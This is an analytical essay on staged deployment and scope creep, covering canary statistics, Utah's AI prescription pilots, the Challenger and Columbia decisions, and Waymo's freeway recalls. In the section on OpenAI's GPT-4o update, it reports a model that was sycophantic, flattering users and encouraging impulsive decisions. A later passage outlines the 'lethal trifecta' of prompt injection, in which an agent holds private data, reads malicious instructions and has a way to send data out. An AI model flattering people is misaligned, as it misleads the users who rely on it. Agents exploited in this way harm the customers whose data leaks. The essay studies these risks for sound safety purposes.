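The hardest choice is what to measure. Google recommends using a few measures, about a dozen at most, that track problems users would notice, such as failed requests and slow responses. These work well for a website, but they would miss an agent's refund to the wrong person, which goes through quickly and without an error message. The retailer therefore needs someone to compare the canary's refunds with the carrier's records.

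Davidovich and Chamley, in *Canary analysis*, report an estimate from Waze, the navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. That is a large benefit from one precaution, but other precautions are needed to prevent the rest.

### Feature flags and percentage rollouts

A feature flag is a switch that turns a function on or off for chosen users without releasing new software. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's handbook, explains that if a release contains several new functions, the operator can use flags to turn them on one at a time and switch off only those that fail.

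The retailer could have separate flags for memory, auto-approve and late-parcel refunds. If wrong refunds rise after it turns on memory alone, it knows to check memory first. If it turned on all three on the same morning, it wouldn't know which to check first. Google similarly advises against overlapping canaries because they can contaminate each other's results.

Testing functions one at a time can still miss a bad combination. Ten flags allow 1,024 combinations, so the retailer can't try them all, but its last stage before full release can at least use the exact combination it plans to keep.

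In a percentage rollout, the operator releases the function to a growing share of users, such as 1%, then 5%, 25% and 100%. The operator should choose these users at random, because volunteers may be more skilled or more forgiving than other users and may bring easier work. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, started as an option that developers had to turn on, so its first users were volunteers.

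### How long it takes to see a failure

Suppose a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 tasks, and the canary handles 1,000 tasks a day. The chance of at least one failure in a day is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 10%. By the rule of three in reverse, reaching a 95% chance of at least one failure takes about 30,000 tasks, or 30 days.

| How often the failure occurs | Chance of at least one in a day | Time for a 95% chance of at least one |
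|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 tasks | Over 99.9% | About 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300 days |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | About 8 years |

Raising the percentage speeds this up but exposes more people. In the next table, a company's agents handle 20,000 tasks a day, each stage lasts one week, and the failure again occurs once in 10,000 tasks.

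| Stage | Tasks in the stage | Total so far | Chance of at least one failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 1,400 | 1,400 | 13% |
| 5% | 7,000 | 8,400 | 57% |
| 25% | 35,000 | 43,400 | 99% |

The company should expect about four failures over the three weeks, compared with 42 if it had launched to everyone on the first day. But there is a more than 40% chance that this failure won't appear in either of the first two stages, so a clean week at 5% is too early for the team to relax.

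A small canary reveals failures slowly when an operator has little traffic. The retailer's agent handles about 40 refund requests a day, so a 5% canary would get two a day. At that rate, it would take about 150 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that affects one refund in 100. A 5% canary is sensible for a company with millions of users, but the retailer needs a much larger share, or a shadow run that covers every request.

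These figures also assume that a single failure is enough to judge the agent, which isn't true if employees sometimes make the same mistake. If employees pay 1% of refunds wrongly and the agent pays 1.5% wrongly, the canary needs roughly 5,000 refunds to have an 80% chance of showing a clear difference, even with a control group 19 times larger.

### What small stages miss

Some failures take time to surface. A customer may not notice a missing refund until the next card statement, so a two-week canary could end before the first complaint arrives.

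Some problems appear only at scale, such as many robotaxis blocking the same streets at once. Google notes that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary release run at a quiet hour may miss them.

Attacks don't follow an average rate. If the retailer puts 5% of customers in the canary and 20 dishonest customers each try a new trick, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 is in the canary. Someone who does find a weakness has a reason to keep quiet until the refund limit goes up. More days of ordinary traffic won't solve this, so the retailer has to test with its own attacks.

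Finally, someone has to recognize the failure, and more exposure won't help if nobody is looking for that kind of failure. If the retailer notices only a third of wrong refunds, the 30 days become 90.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI ran into that problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI released it on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

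OpenAI had first tested the update on a small scale. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline tests generally looked good and that users who tried the update in A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy that could confirm or dismiss their concern. It launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

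A longer or larger A/B test would probably not have changed the result. People often like a chatbot that agrees with them, so their approval was a poor way to detect this fault, and testing ten times as many users would only have made the favorable figure more precise. The training had a similar weakness because the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable answers.

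OpenAI announced that it would now explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch. Problems such as deception or a bad personality would be reasons to block a launch, even if the A/B results looked good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. OpenAI also promised more hands-on testing, tests for sycophancy, and an optional early phase in which volunteers could try a model and comment on it. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarizes the lesson as testing for behavior problems like any other safety risk.

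The volunteers will help only if they notice problems that users in the A/B test missed. The change to the approval process matters more because it lets a tester's doubt count before anyone has quantified it.

### Utah's rule for AI prescriptions

Utah has put in writing how an AI system can gain more independence. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without an office visit. The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments.

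*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot with three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. From then until the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews each one afterward. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

The table shows what a perfect record would establish at each stage, assuming one prescription per patient. The last row uses a hypothetical sample of 20 prescriptions a week for 40 weeks, because the result depends on the weekly sample size.

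| Stage | Prescriptions checked so far | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong prescriptions per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before issue | 100 | 3% | 300 |
| Review afterward | 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| Weekly sample | 1,300 | 0.23% | 23 |

The AI therefore starts to act alone when its error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for acne creams but would not be for heart drugs. In the last stage, one week without errors is very weak evidence, since 20 correct prescriptions put the upper bound on the error rate at about 14%. The weekly samples are therefore useful only when combined across weeks.

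A perfect record is also unlikely. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). At exactly 96%, the chance of 100 agreements in a row would be less than 2%. The rule therefore has to state how much disagreement is too much.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes different stages from those in the press. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription. A company can apply to advance only after "hundreds of cases" with at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", which are rules that exclude certain patients, such as those who are pregnant or under 18. Physicians then review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them, and in the last stage they audit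 at least 10% each month. The binding terms are in Nolla's proposal, which the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) incorporates.

The two accounts would produce different evidence. A company with 100 patients has not had hundreds of cases unless many of those patients return. The true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10% after 95 agreements in 100 cases, but only about 7% after 475 in 500.

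Applying the thresholds still takes judgement. Two good dermatologists might choose different creams for the same face, so someone has to decide which disagreements count as errors and how serious they are. Someone also has to decide how long agreement must last to be "sustained". The requirement for no missed hard stops is a stronger test when more patients should have triggered one. If only ten of the first 500 patients are pregnant and the AI stops all ten, it could still plausibly miss a quarter of such cases.

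The reviewers can also miss errors. A physician who reads the record afterward sees the answers the patient gave and may be unable to tell that one was false. One member of the physician team overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser, so he has a stake in the result. The office says that it verifies the key figures itself and that outside auditors examine the decision logs and stress-test the safeguards.

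The rule's strongest provisions are about stopping. A company that misses a benchmark does not advance. The company must report a severe adverse event or a critical system failure within 24 hours, after which the AI loses its independence until further notice and physicians go back to reviewing everything. Nolla also cannot use its permission for services outside its proposal, and every party has to sign any change to that proposal. Nobody at Nolla can therefore add an oral drug with one menu choice, which is all an employee at the retailer needs to widen an agent's scope.

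Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the agreement does not settle whether Nolla's system needs FDA clearance.

### Early results from Doctronic

Nolla's pilot is too new to have results, but Utah has published some from an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for common conditions. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the renewals reach a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review them afterward, and then they check 5–10% each month.

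After about three months, the pilot was still in its first phase. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk from every reported disagreement between its AI and its clinicians as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, which ordinary patients might never have exposed. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit and thought it was too early to judge overall performance.

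Those results provide little evidence about how well the AI performs alone, because a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request. They do show that the stage continued after its novelty had worn off.

The state later changed the rule for leaving that stage. At first, Doctronic could advance after a total of 250 prescriptions, so enough blood pressure renewals could have let antidepressants advance too. Now each group of drugs needs its own 250 prescriptions, and the office must still approve the move. If all 250 were clean, the upper bound for that group would be 1.2%. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

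Doctors on Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot but could not stop it. On April 20, 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the department declined to suspend the pilot and found that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The board has since set up a working group that comments on proposals, but the power to end a pilot early belongs to the AI office, which is also responsible for encouraging innovation.

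### A stage that could change the retailer's mind

The retailer can write its plan for auto-approve on one page, starting with a specific question to test in this stage, whose answer could go either way. For example, when the agent acts alone on lost parcels worth up to $50, does it pay wrongly about 0.5% of the time, which the retailer can afford, or closer to 2%, which it can't?

The retailer needs about 600 refunds to answer this question. If half of its customers are in the canary, the agent will handle 20 refunds a day and reach 600 in 30 days. An employee checks every refund against the carrier's record on the day the agent pays it, so the retailer doesn't have to rely on complaints. The retailer then waits for late deliveries and card statements before it decides whether to expand the rollout.

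The retailer turns off auto-approve at the seventh wrong refund. An agent with a 0.5% error rate would make about three mistakes in 600 refunds and would reach seven only about 3% of the time. An agent with a 2% error rate would make about 12, and the rule would stop it about 95% of the time. If the daily checks work, the retailer should lose little more than $350 before turning auto-approve off. The retailer can stop a stage early but should never advance early, because a team that checks the figures every day and advances as soon as they look good will sometimes promote a bad agent that has made few mistakes by chance.

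The finance manager, whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch, can turn auto-approve off without asking the support team, and must be able to do so even when the numbers look fine. If there have been only six wrong refunds but all six went to customers who told the same new story, the manager should turn it off without waiting for another.

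## How small expansions add up

Scope creep is the growth of an envelope through many small changes whose combined effect nobody reviewed. The retailer could stage every change carefully, stop the ones that fail, and still end up with an agent that nobody would have approved as a whole. Each rollout compares a new version only with the one just before it, so after ten rollouts nobody may have compared the latest version with the first.

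NASA's space shuttle program is a well-documented case of a safety standard moving in small steps. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, were meant to seal. Engineers had been finding damage on O-rings from earlier flights since 1981.

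### The Challenger decisions

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, describes how she reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the joint from NASA's archives. She found a five-step sequence that repeated launch after launch:

1. Engineers find damage that the design did not predict and treat it as a possible danger.
2. NASA officially acknowledges the problem.
3. Engineers analyze the damage and run tests.
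4. NASA officially accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle flies again and returns safely.

The safe return then became part of the case for accepting similar damage next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own standard because earlier ones did no visible harm.

The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the damage flight by flight:

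| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | The first erosion of a primary O-ring in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Kept flying, and the next flight had no damage |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted some erosion, because analysis put the maximum at 0.090 inches and a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion had held in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past primary rings after a launch at 53°F, the coldest so far | Accepted the risk |
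| April 1985 | A primary ring eroded by 0.171 inches that had never sealed, and erosion of the backup ring | Imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it before each later flight |

The original design allowed for no erosion. By 1984, engineers were comparing the damage with how much a ring could lose and still work, and the laboratory test left a margin of only 0.005 inches over the erosion they predicted. The erosion found in 1985 was nearly twice the predicted maximum.

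The failed ring was in a nozzle joint. At the commission's hearings, the astronaut Sally Ride suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, that if the analysis of that joint had been wrong, the analysis of the other joints was suspect too. Mulloy replied that engineers had found a specific cause. Their leak test of that joint had used too little pressure to reveal a bad ring behind the protective putty, so they would now use more. But higher pressure also blew more holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. As NASA raised the test pressure in steps, the share of flights with nozzle O-ring problems rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%.

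Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the chance of disaster was still about 12% per launch. The booster joint was at 31°F that morning, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, so the record didn't cover those conditions.

### Why following the rules didn't help

Vaughan began her research with a hypothesis similar to the way people often retell this, that managers knew the danger and broke the rules to keep to a schedule. She abandoned that hypothesis.

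Members of the commission took "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it. Vaughan found that at NASA a constraint required an extra review before launch, and a waiver was the signed document recording an exception after that review. The phrase "acceptable risk" also looked damning on the booster charts, but under NASA's procedures it appeared on the charts for every part of the shuttle. The engineers who argued against the final launch had themselves written many of the analyses in which earlier damage was accepted.

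NASA did not follow every rule. The commission found that managers failed to report the 1985 launch constraint to a higher level, and that nobody entered the 1981 erosion in the problem-tracking system. But Vaughan claims that the central decisions, to keep accepting more damage, went through the proper process, and that managers and engineers agreed to them. Schedule pressure mattered because it made compromises between cost, time and safety seem normal.

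The case also lost detail as it moved up through the Flight Readiness Review. Engineers argued for whole days at the lowest level, but by the top level the case had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes. Senior reviewers knew about the O-ring damage and the engineers' conclusion that it was acceptable, but they did not receive most of the contradictory data.

An investigator who looked only for rule-breakers at the retailer could likewise find none. Every change might have a ticket, a sensible reason and a manager's approval.

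### Columbia and the return of the pattern

In February 2003, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its wing during launch. The design did not allow for foam strikes either. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers accepted the first strikes and then treated later ones as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected. It compares their experience base to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger and larger deviations. In October 2002, after a large piece of foam had damaged a booster, managers gave the problem a lower status than they had given similar earlier events.

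The space shuttle's foam was already a known problem in 1986. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the shuttle program's manager cited NASA's handling of the foam problem to the Challenger inquiry as an example of good risk management.

NASA stopped flights, sometimes for months, to fix faulty wiring and other defects that plainly threatened the shuttle. The problems it allowed to grow were ones the shuttle had already survived on earlier flights.

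Columbia is a second case, but it does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory. She explains in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the board's staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

### Why the pressure runs one way

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a more general model of drift. He pictured an organization's daily work as a point moving inside three boundaries. Crossing the first means the organization runs out of money, crossing the second means its staff cannot cope with the workload, and crossing the third means it has accidents. Managers push the work away from the first boundary and staff push it away from the second, and both move it toward accidents.

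People can see costs and workload every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they cross it. Extra safeguards can make the boundary harder to see. If an employee stops reading refund requests carefully, no harm results as long as the agent is right or a cap on the payment account catches the error. Someone may then raise the cap because it never seems to be needed.

Rasmussen's model explains the direction of drift, but it has no units, so the retailer cannot use it to measure how far the agent is from the boundary or how fast it is approaching.

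Near misses could serve as warnings, but people often misread them. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) defines a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In the paper's first experiment, students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success.

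In later experiments, all participants saw the same data on the chance of failure, and some also read about earlier near misses. Those who read about the near misses chose the riskier option more often. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that these people felt safer without having properly revised their estimate of the probability of failure. A good record can be a legitimate reason to lower that estimate, but these participants took more risk without doing so.

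The retailer's agent might similarly try to refund the wrong customer and fail only because that customer's card has expired. The payment log would show a failed transaction and no loss. Unless someone records the attempt as a wrong refund, it will count toward the clean record used to justify the next expansion.

### Drift or learning?

Hindsight makes drift look more obvious than it was. NASA had placed more than 700 shuttle parts in the same top category of danger as the booster joint. People who work backward from an accident will find accepted warnings, but they would also find them in the history of parts that never failed. Vaughan noticed the same bias in the Challenger inquiry. Fifteen working engineers joined the conference call the night before the launch, and the commission called as witnesses only the seven who had opposed the launch.

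A fair test of the theory would need to include organizations that relaxed their standards and had no accident. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, offers a partial test by comparing NASA with US air traffic control, which was also short of money but stayed safe. She attributes that safety to controllers' habit of openly disputing and negotiating decisions with one another. But airplanes are standardized and the shuttle was experimental, so the comparison can't show how much this habit contributed.

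To the people involved, drift is hard to tell from learning, because both look like a series of successes followed by a wider limit. NASA's engineers were learning by doing, and some of what they learned was true. A robotaxi operator that never let a good record change its limits could not expand beyond its first neighborhood.

One useful difference is how engineers respond when a prediction fails. Engineers who understand how an O-ring erodes can predict how deep the damage will go, and if it goes much deeper, they should reconsider every decision that relied on that prediction. After finding erosion of 0.171 inches, NASA adopted a new explanation and a new test pressure but kept flying. Even this difference is easier to see afterward, because NASA's explanation was plausible at the time. The Columbia board concluded that in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, engineers understood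 what was happening but never why.

### The arithmetic of accumulation

If the retailer makes ten changes to its agent, and each raises the rate of wrong refunds by 20% over the previous version, the final rate will be about 6.2 times the original (1.2¹⁰).

| Changes so far | Increase over the previous version | Compared with the start | Wrong refunds, if the rate began at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
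| 1 | 20% | 1.2 times | 0.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.1 times | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20% | 4.3 times | 2.1% |
| 10 | 20% | 6.2 times | 3.1% |

The retailer had decided it could accept an error rate of 0.5% but not 2%. The rate passed 2% at the eighth change, which was no larger than any of the seven before it.

Comparing neighboring versions is unlikely to reveal this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, the retailer would need to check about 86,000 refunds from each version. At 40 a day, that is almost six years of refunds per version. Comparing the first version with the tenth would take only around 500 refunds from each, or less than two weeks of refunds per version. The total increase is far easier to measure than any single step, if someone kept a record of how the first version performed.

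As an agent gains tools, the number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of tools. An agent with 5 tools has 10 possible pairs, while an agent with 15 has 105. The number of possible groups of three rises from 10 to 455. If the retailer tests each of the ten new tools only by itself, it leaves 95 new pairs untested.

Groups of three matter because some attacks need private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" (*AI state of the union*, notes on a 2026 interview with him). At the retailer, one manager might approve access to order records, another might connect customer messages, and a third might add an email tool. The third approval would create the danger, even though that manager had only agreed to let the agent send email.

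The sixfold figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because some changes reduce risk. Five changes that each raise risk by 20% and five that each cut it by 20% would together leave it 18% lower than at the start. The retailer therefore cannot tell from the number of changes alone whether its own total risk has risen or fallen.

### Has this happened with AI agents?

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a 2025 essay on his blog, Embrace The Red. He uses Vaughan's term for gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he argues that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security."

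According to daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a summary of Rehberger's essay, part of the essay's evidence is that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all acknowledge weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and unintended code execution. Rehberger blames competition for the decision to deploy such systems anyway, often without proper sandboxing, narrow permissions or human oversight.

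This is good evidence that companies accept a known risk, but weaker evidence of drift, which requires a standard that changed over time. Rehberger's warning would be more convincing if it included a named company's limits at two dates and a record of why they changed. Many agent users could not supply such a record, since few public code repositories declare any permission scope for their agents. NASA's engineers had a written standard and analyzed each departure from it. Someone who chooses "always allow" may have no standard and do no analysis, which could be more dangerous than drift but is a different failure.

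Willison summarizes the concept as organizations "ignoring safety protocols or otherwise relaxing their standards", which is also close to the popular version that Vaughan rejected. A company that took this summary literally might look for disobedient employees and miss a series of properly approved changes.

Willison acknowledged in December 2025 that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. In the 2026 interview, published by Lenny's Newsletter, he still expected prompt injection to lead to a "Challenger disaster" for AI. According to the interview notes, he had predicted one for three years running. A prediction without a date is hard to test, especially if each year without a disaster counts as further evidence of growing complacency.

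Willison (2026) has noticed a change in software development too. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, he describes the "disturbing realization" that the two practices are converging. Vibe coding means accepting code from an AI without reviewing it, while agentic engineering is how professionals are supposed to work with coding agents. His account is useful because he understands the risk well, but it comes from only one developer.

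A more favorable explanation for people's growing trust in agents is that users may be learning which tasks an agent does well and moving their attention to the others. Anthropic's February 2026 figures fit this explanation, because experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often. The figures also fit drift, if users mostly interrupted slow or unhelpful work and let dangerous actions through.

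The two explanations predict different results, so a company could check which one describes its own staff:

| What to observe | If people are drifting | If people are becoming more skilled |
|---|---|---|
| How many planted errors they catch after months of use | Fewer than before | As many or more, at least among serious errors |
| Which actions they still check | Whichever ones produce a prompt | The ones that are costly or hard to undo |
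| What they do after a near miss | Leave the limit alone, because nothing went wrong | Tighten the limit until they know the cause |
| Why they widened the last limit | The previous setting caused no trouble | Results from work of the new kind |
| Whether they ever remove permissions | Almost never | Regularly, as tasks end |

Planted errors are the most informative of these because they measure attention directly. In Anthropic's August experiment, testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which is evidence of drift within a single session. The experiment didn't test how a developer's judgement changes over a year. A better study would follow the same people for months on their own projects and account for changes in the difficulty of their work.

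### Are robotaxis immune?

California's permits protect robotaxi companies from unrecorded scope creep. Each permit describes the whole approved operating domain, so nobody has to reconstruct it from old settings and tickets. A company also cannot add a district without leaving a public record.

Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers, whose crash rate does not change when Waymo releases new software. An outside benchmark limits drift but can still allow a lot of it. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles could rise by 20% nine times in a row and still be below the human rate of 3.77. Waymo's unpublished internal targets might stop such a rise much sooner.

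The approvals are cumulative. The DMV treats each amendment as a change to the permit already in force, and once it approves a higher speed, the next 15 mph allowance starts from that speed. No expiry date triggers a new review of the whole domain. If a company spread the minimum of 25,000 test miles evenly over a territory the size of Waymo's 18 counties, each county would get about 1,400 miles.

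A formal review is not enough by itself, since NASA's had four levels and still fell short. The DMV depends on the company's description of its evidence, much as NASA's senior reviewers depended on summaries from lower levels.

Koopman criticizes three failed quick fixes at Waymo. They partly resemble the sequence Vaughan found, but each ended in a recall, which put the fault on the public record. Waymo's standard drifted in between if its reviewers accepted behavior they would earlier have rejected, but the public record is not enough to tell whether they did.

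After four doublings like those of Tesla's Austin zone, 94% of a robotaxi zone lies outside the original area, even though each expansion added only as much territory as the company already served. Companies face fewer outside checks on this growth in places where they don't need approval for each expansion.

### Auditing the total

A cumulative audit compares the present envelope with the last one that somebody validated as a whole. For the retailer, it could have six steps:

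1. Find the record of the last full validation, including the model, tools, instructions, account rights and test results. If there isn't one, treat the whole envelope as unvalidated.
2. Copy the present settings and account rights directly from the systems that enforce them. A list of approved changes would omit those that nobody submitted for approval.
3. Put the two envelopes side by side and calculate the totals.
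4. For each difference, find the evidence behind it, and note whether that evidence came from the new kind of work or only from a clean record on the old kind.
5. Read the original reports of incidents and near misses since the last validation, and look for problems that someone has accepted more than once.
6. Revalidate the present envelope as a whole, or return to the old one until there is time to do so.

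Suppose the retailer validated its agent in January and had no trigger list in force during the year. By December, the comparison might look like this:

| What the auditor compares | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 5 | 15 |
| Pairs of tools | 10 | 105 |
| Reasons for a refund | Lost parcels | Lost, late, damaged and incorrect orders |
| Refund limit without approval | $50 | $75 |
| Refund requests per day | 40 | 120 |
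| Most the agent can pay out in a day without approval | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Sources that outsiders can write to | Messages | Messages, photos and product reviews |
| Permissions on the agent's accounts | 12 | 40 |
| Permissions used in the past 90 days | 11 | 14 |

The maximum daily payout rose 4.5-fold, although the refund limit rose by only half, which might not worry anyone on its own. The January tests covered only one of the four reasons for paying.

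The revalidation should use the January pass marks unless someone gives a written reason for changing them. If the retailer instead sets the pass marks at whatever the agent now achieves, it will be accepting a year of drift as the new standard. Both validations should include the same sample of real refunds, checked in the same way, so that the retailer can compare the error rates directly.

The retailer also has to decide in advance when the next full revalidation is due. It could choose six months or an estimated 50% increase in total risk since the last one, whichever comes first. Two changes that each add 20% would bring the total to 44%, and a third would take it over the limit. The retailer needs the fixed date as well because these estimates will be rough, and a team that wants to avoid an audit can estimate low. A step-by-step rule can't replace the fixed date, even if it stops people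 from splitting a large change into small ones, because suppliers, customers and employees' habits also change.

The auditor should not report to the manager of the support team. After the Challenger accident, NASA redid its failure analysis, reviewed every problem on its list of critical items and began tracking anomalies over time. But Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that the safety offices at NASA's space centers still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and that later budget cuts undid some of the other improvements.

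The unused permissions are the easiest part of the audit to act on. In this example, the agent used only 14 of its 40 permissions in 90 days. A few of the other 26 may be for rare events, such as a product recall, and the retailer can switch those off until it needs them. The auditor can ask the owner of each remaining permission for a current reason to keep it, and remove it if nobody can give one.

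## Withdrawing an expansion that fails

Withdrawing an expansion that customers rely on is harder than removing a permission that nobody has used for 90 days, which an auditor can do without disturbing anyone. The operator has to accept that its earlier evidence was not good enough, and then decide what new evidence would justify another attempt. Waymo withdrew its freeway service twice in 2026.

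### Waymo's first year on freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles. It gradually opened them to more riders, according to Waymo's *Taking riders further, safely with freeways* (2025). According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), the cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets, and the company added closed-course and simulation tests for freeway conditions. Employees and guests had already been taking freeway rides for more than a year. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* puts the testing at "millions of miles".

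The first failures in the federal record came five months after the launch. Most of the dates below come from NHTSA's reports for the first recall and from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, for the second.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six events in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes |
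| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June 8 | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall | The recall covered 3,871 vehicles |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo updated the software on all its driverless cars | It began to resume freeway operations on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more events in closed freeway lanes | Waymo issued another software update on November 6 |
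| November 9 | Three more cars entered closed lanes | California barred driverless freeway operation on November 11 |
| November 19 | Waymo filed a second freeway recall, covering 4,488 vehicles | It had no permanent fix as of November 30 |

Press reports date the summer return about a month later than the federal record does. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) described it on July 29. A staged return, with public riders last, could explain the gap.

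### What the first validation missed

The San Antonio Observer's *Waymo Launches Freeway Robotaxi Rides For First Time* lists construction among the freeway hazards that Waymo studied before the launch.

According to NHTSA's report, the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car could have detected the cones and still driven between them. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" near a merge, according to The Washington Times (2026). One passenger's impression can't establish the cause, but it fits the second case, with traffic as the other hazard.

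A car could pass one test with cones on an empty track and another with merging traffic on an open freeway without ever facing both at once. The retailer has the same problem when it tests each of its agent's tools separately.

Millions of freeway miles are also weak evidence about this risk unless they included many closed lanes. Suppose the cars had met 100 closures in testing and handled all of them correctly. By the rule of three, their true rate of entering closed lanes could still have been as high as 3%. If the public service then met 50 closures a night, one or two entries a night would have been consistent with the perfect test record.

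The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May. Failures can cluster like this when a fleet shares software, so its record can go from clean to alarming within hours.

The recall report doesn't identify the release in which the fault first appeared. The launch software may have handled closures well, and a later release may have introduced the fault. If so, the mistake was in Waymo's readiness review of that update, and the original decision to open freeways may have been sound.

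### Two fixes in two months

Waymo's Field Safety Committee, which reviews problems that arise in service, began meeting about the Phoenix events on April 20, nine days after the first event and one day after the other five. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced what the report calls "operational mitigations", which improved how the cars learned of freeway closures and responded to them.

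Less than a month after those meetings began, the cars failed in a different way, driving through a line of cones in the Bay Area. In Phoenix, they had missed signs for planned construction, so better information about planned closures could plausibly have helped. After the Bay Area failure, the committee set a stricter condition and kept the restriction until Waymo had found and addressed the root causes.

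Waymo owns all the affected cars, so it could carry out the recall by sending them new software. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), a letter dated June 17, says the remedy was still being developed and freeway driving was restricted in the meantime. The amended recall report of July 2 describes the finished remedy, which is software that recognizes freeway construction better, gives construction more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in a construction zone. Separately, Waymo improved how it identifies planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered one.

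As described, this addressed both causes. But the amended report contains no test results, so a reader can't tell how many closures Waymo tried the new software on or how often the cars still drove into them. Waymo may have had good results and shown them to regulators privately. NHTSA's letter acknowledges the recall but does not certify that the remedy works.

Waymo also began to resume freeway operations only nine days after the first cars received the update, and four days before the last ones did. The cars that returned to freeways may all have had the new software, and Waymo had been able to test it before June 16. Even so, nine days of service is a short time to encounter many unusual closures.

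### Why the repair was not enough

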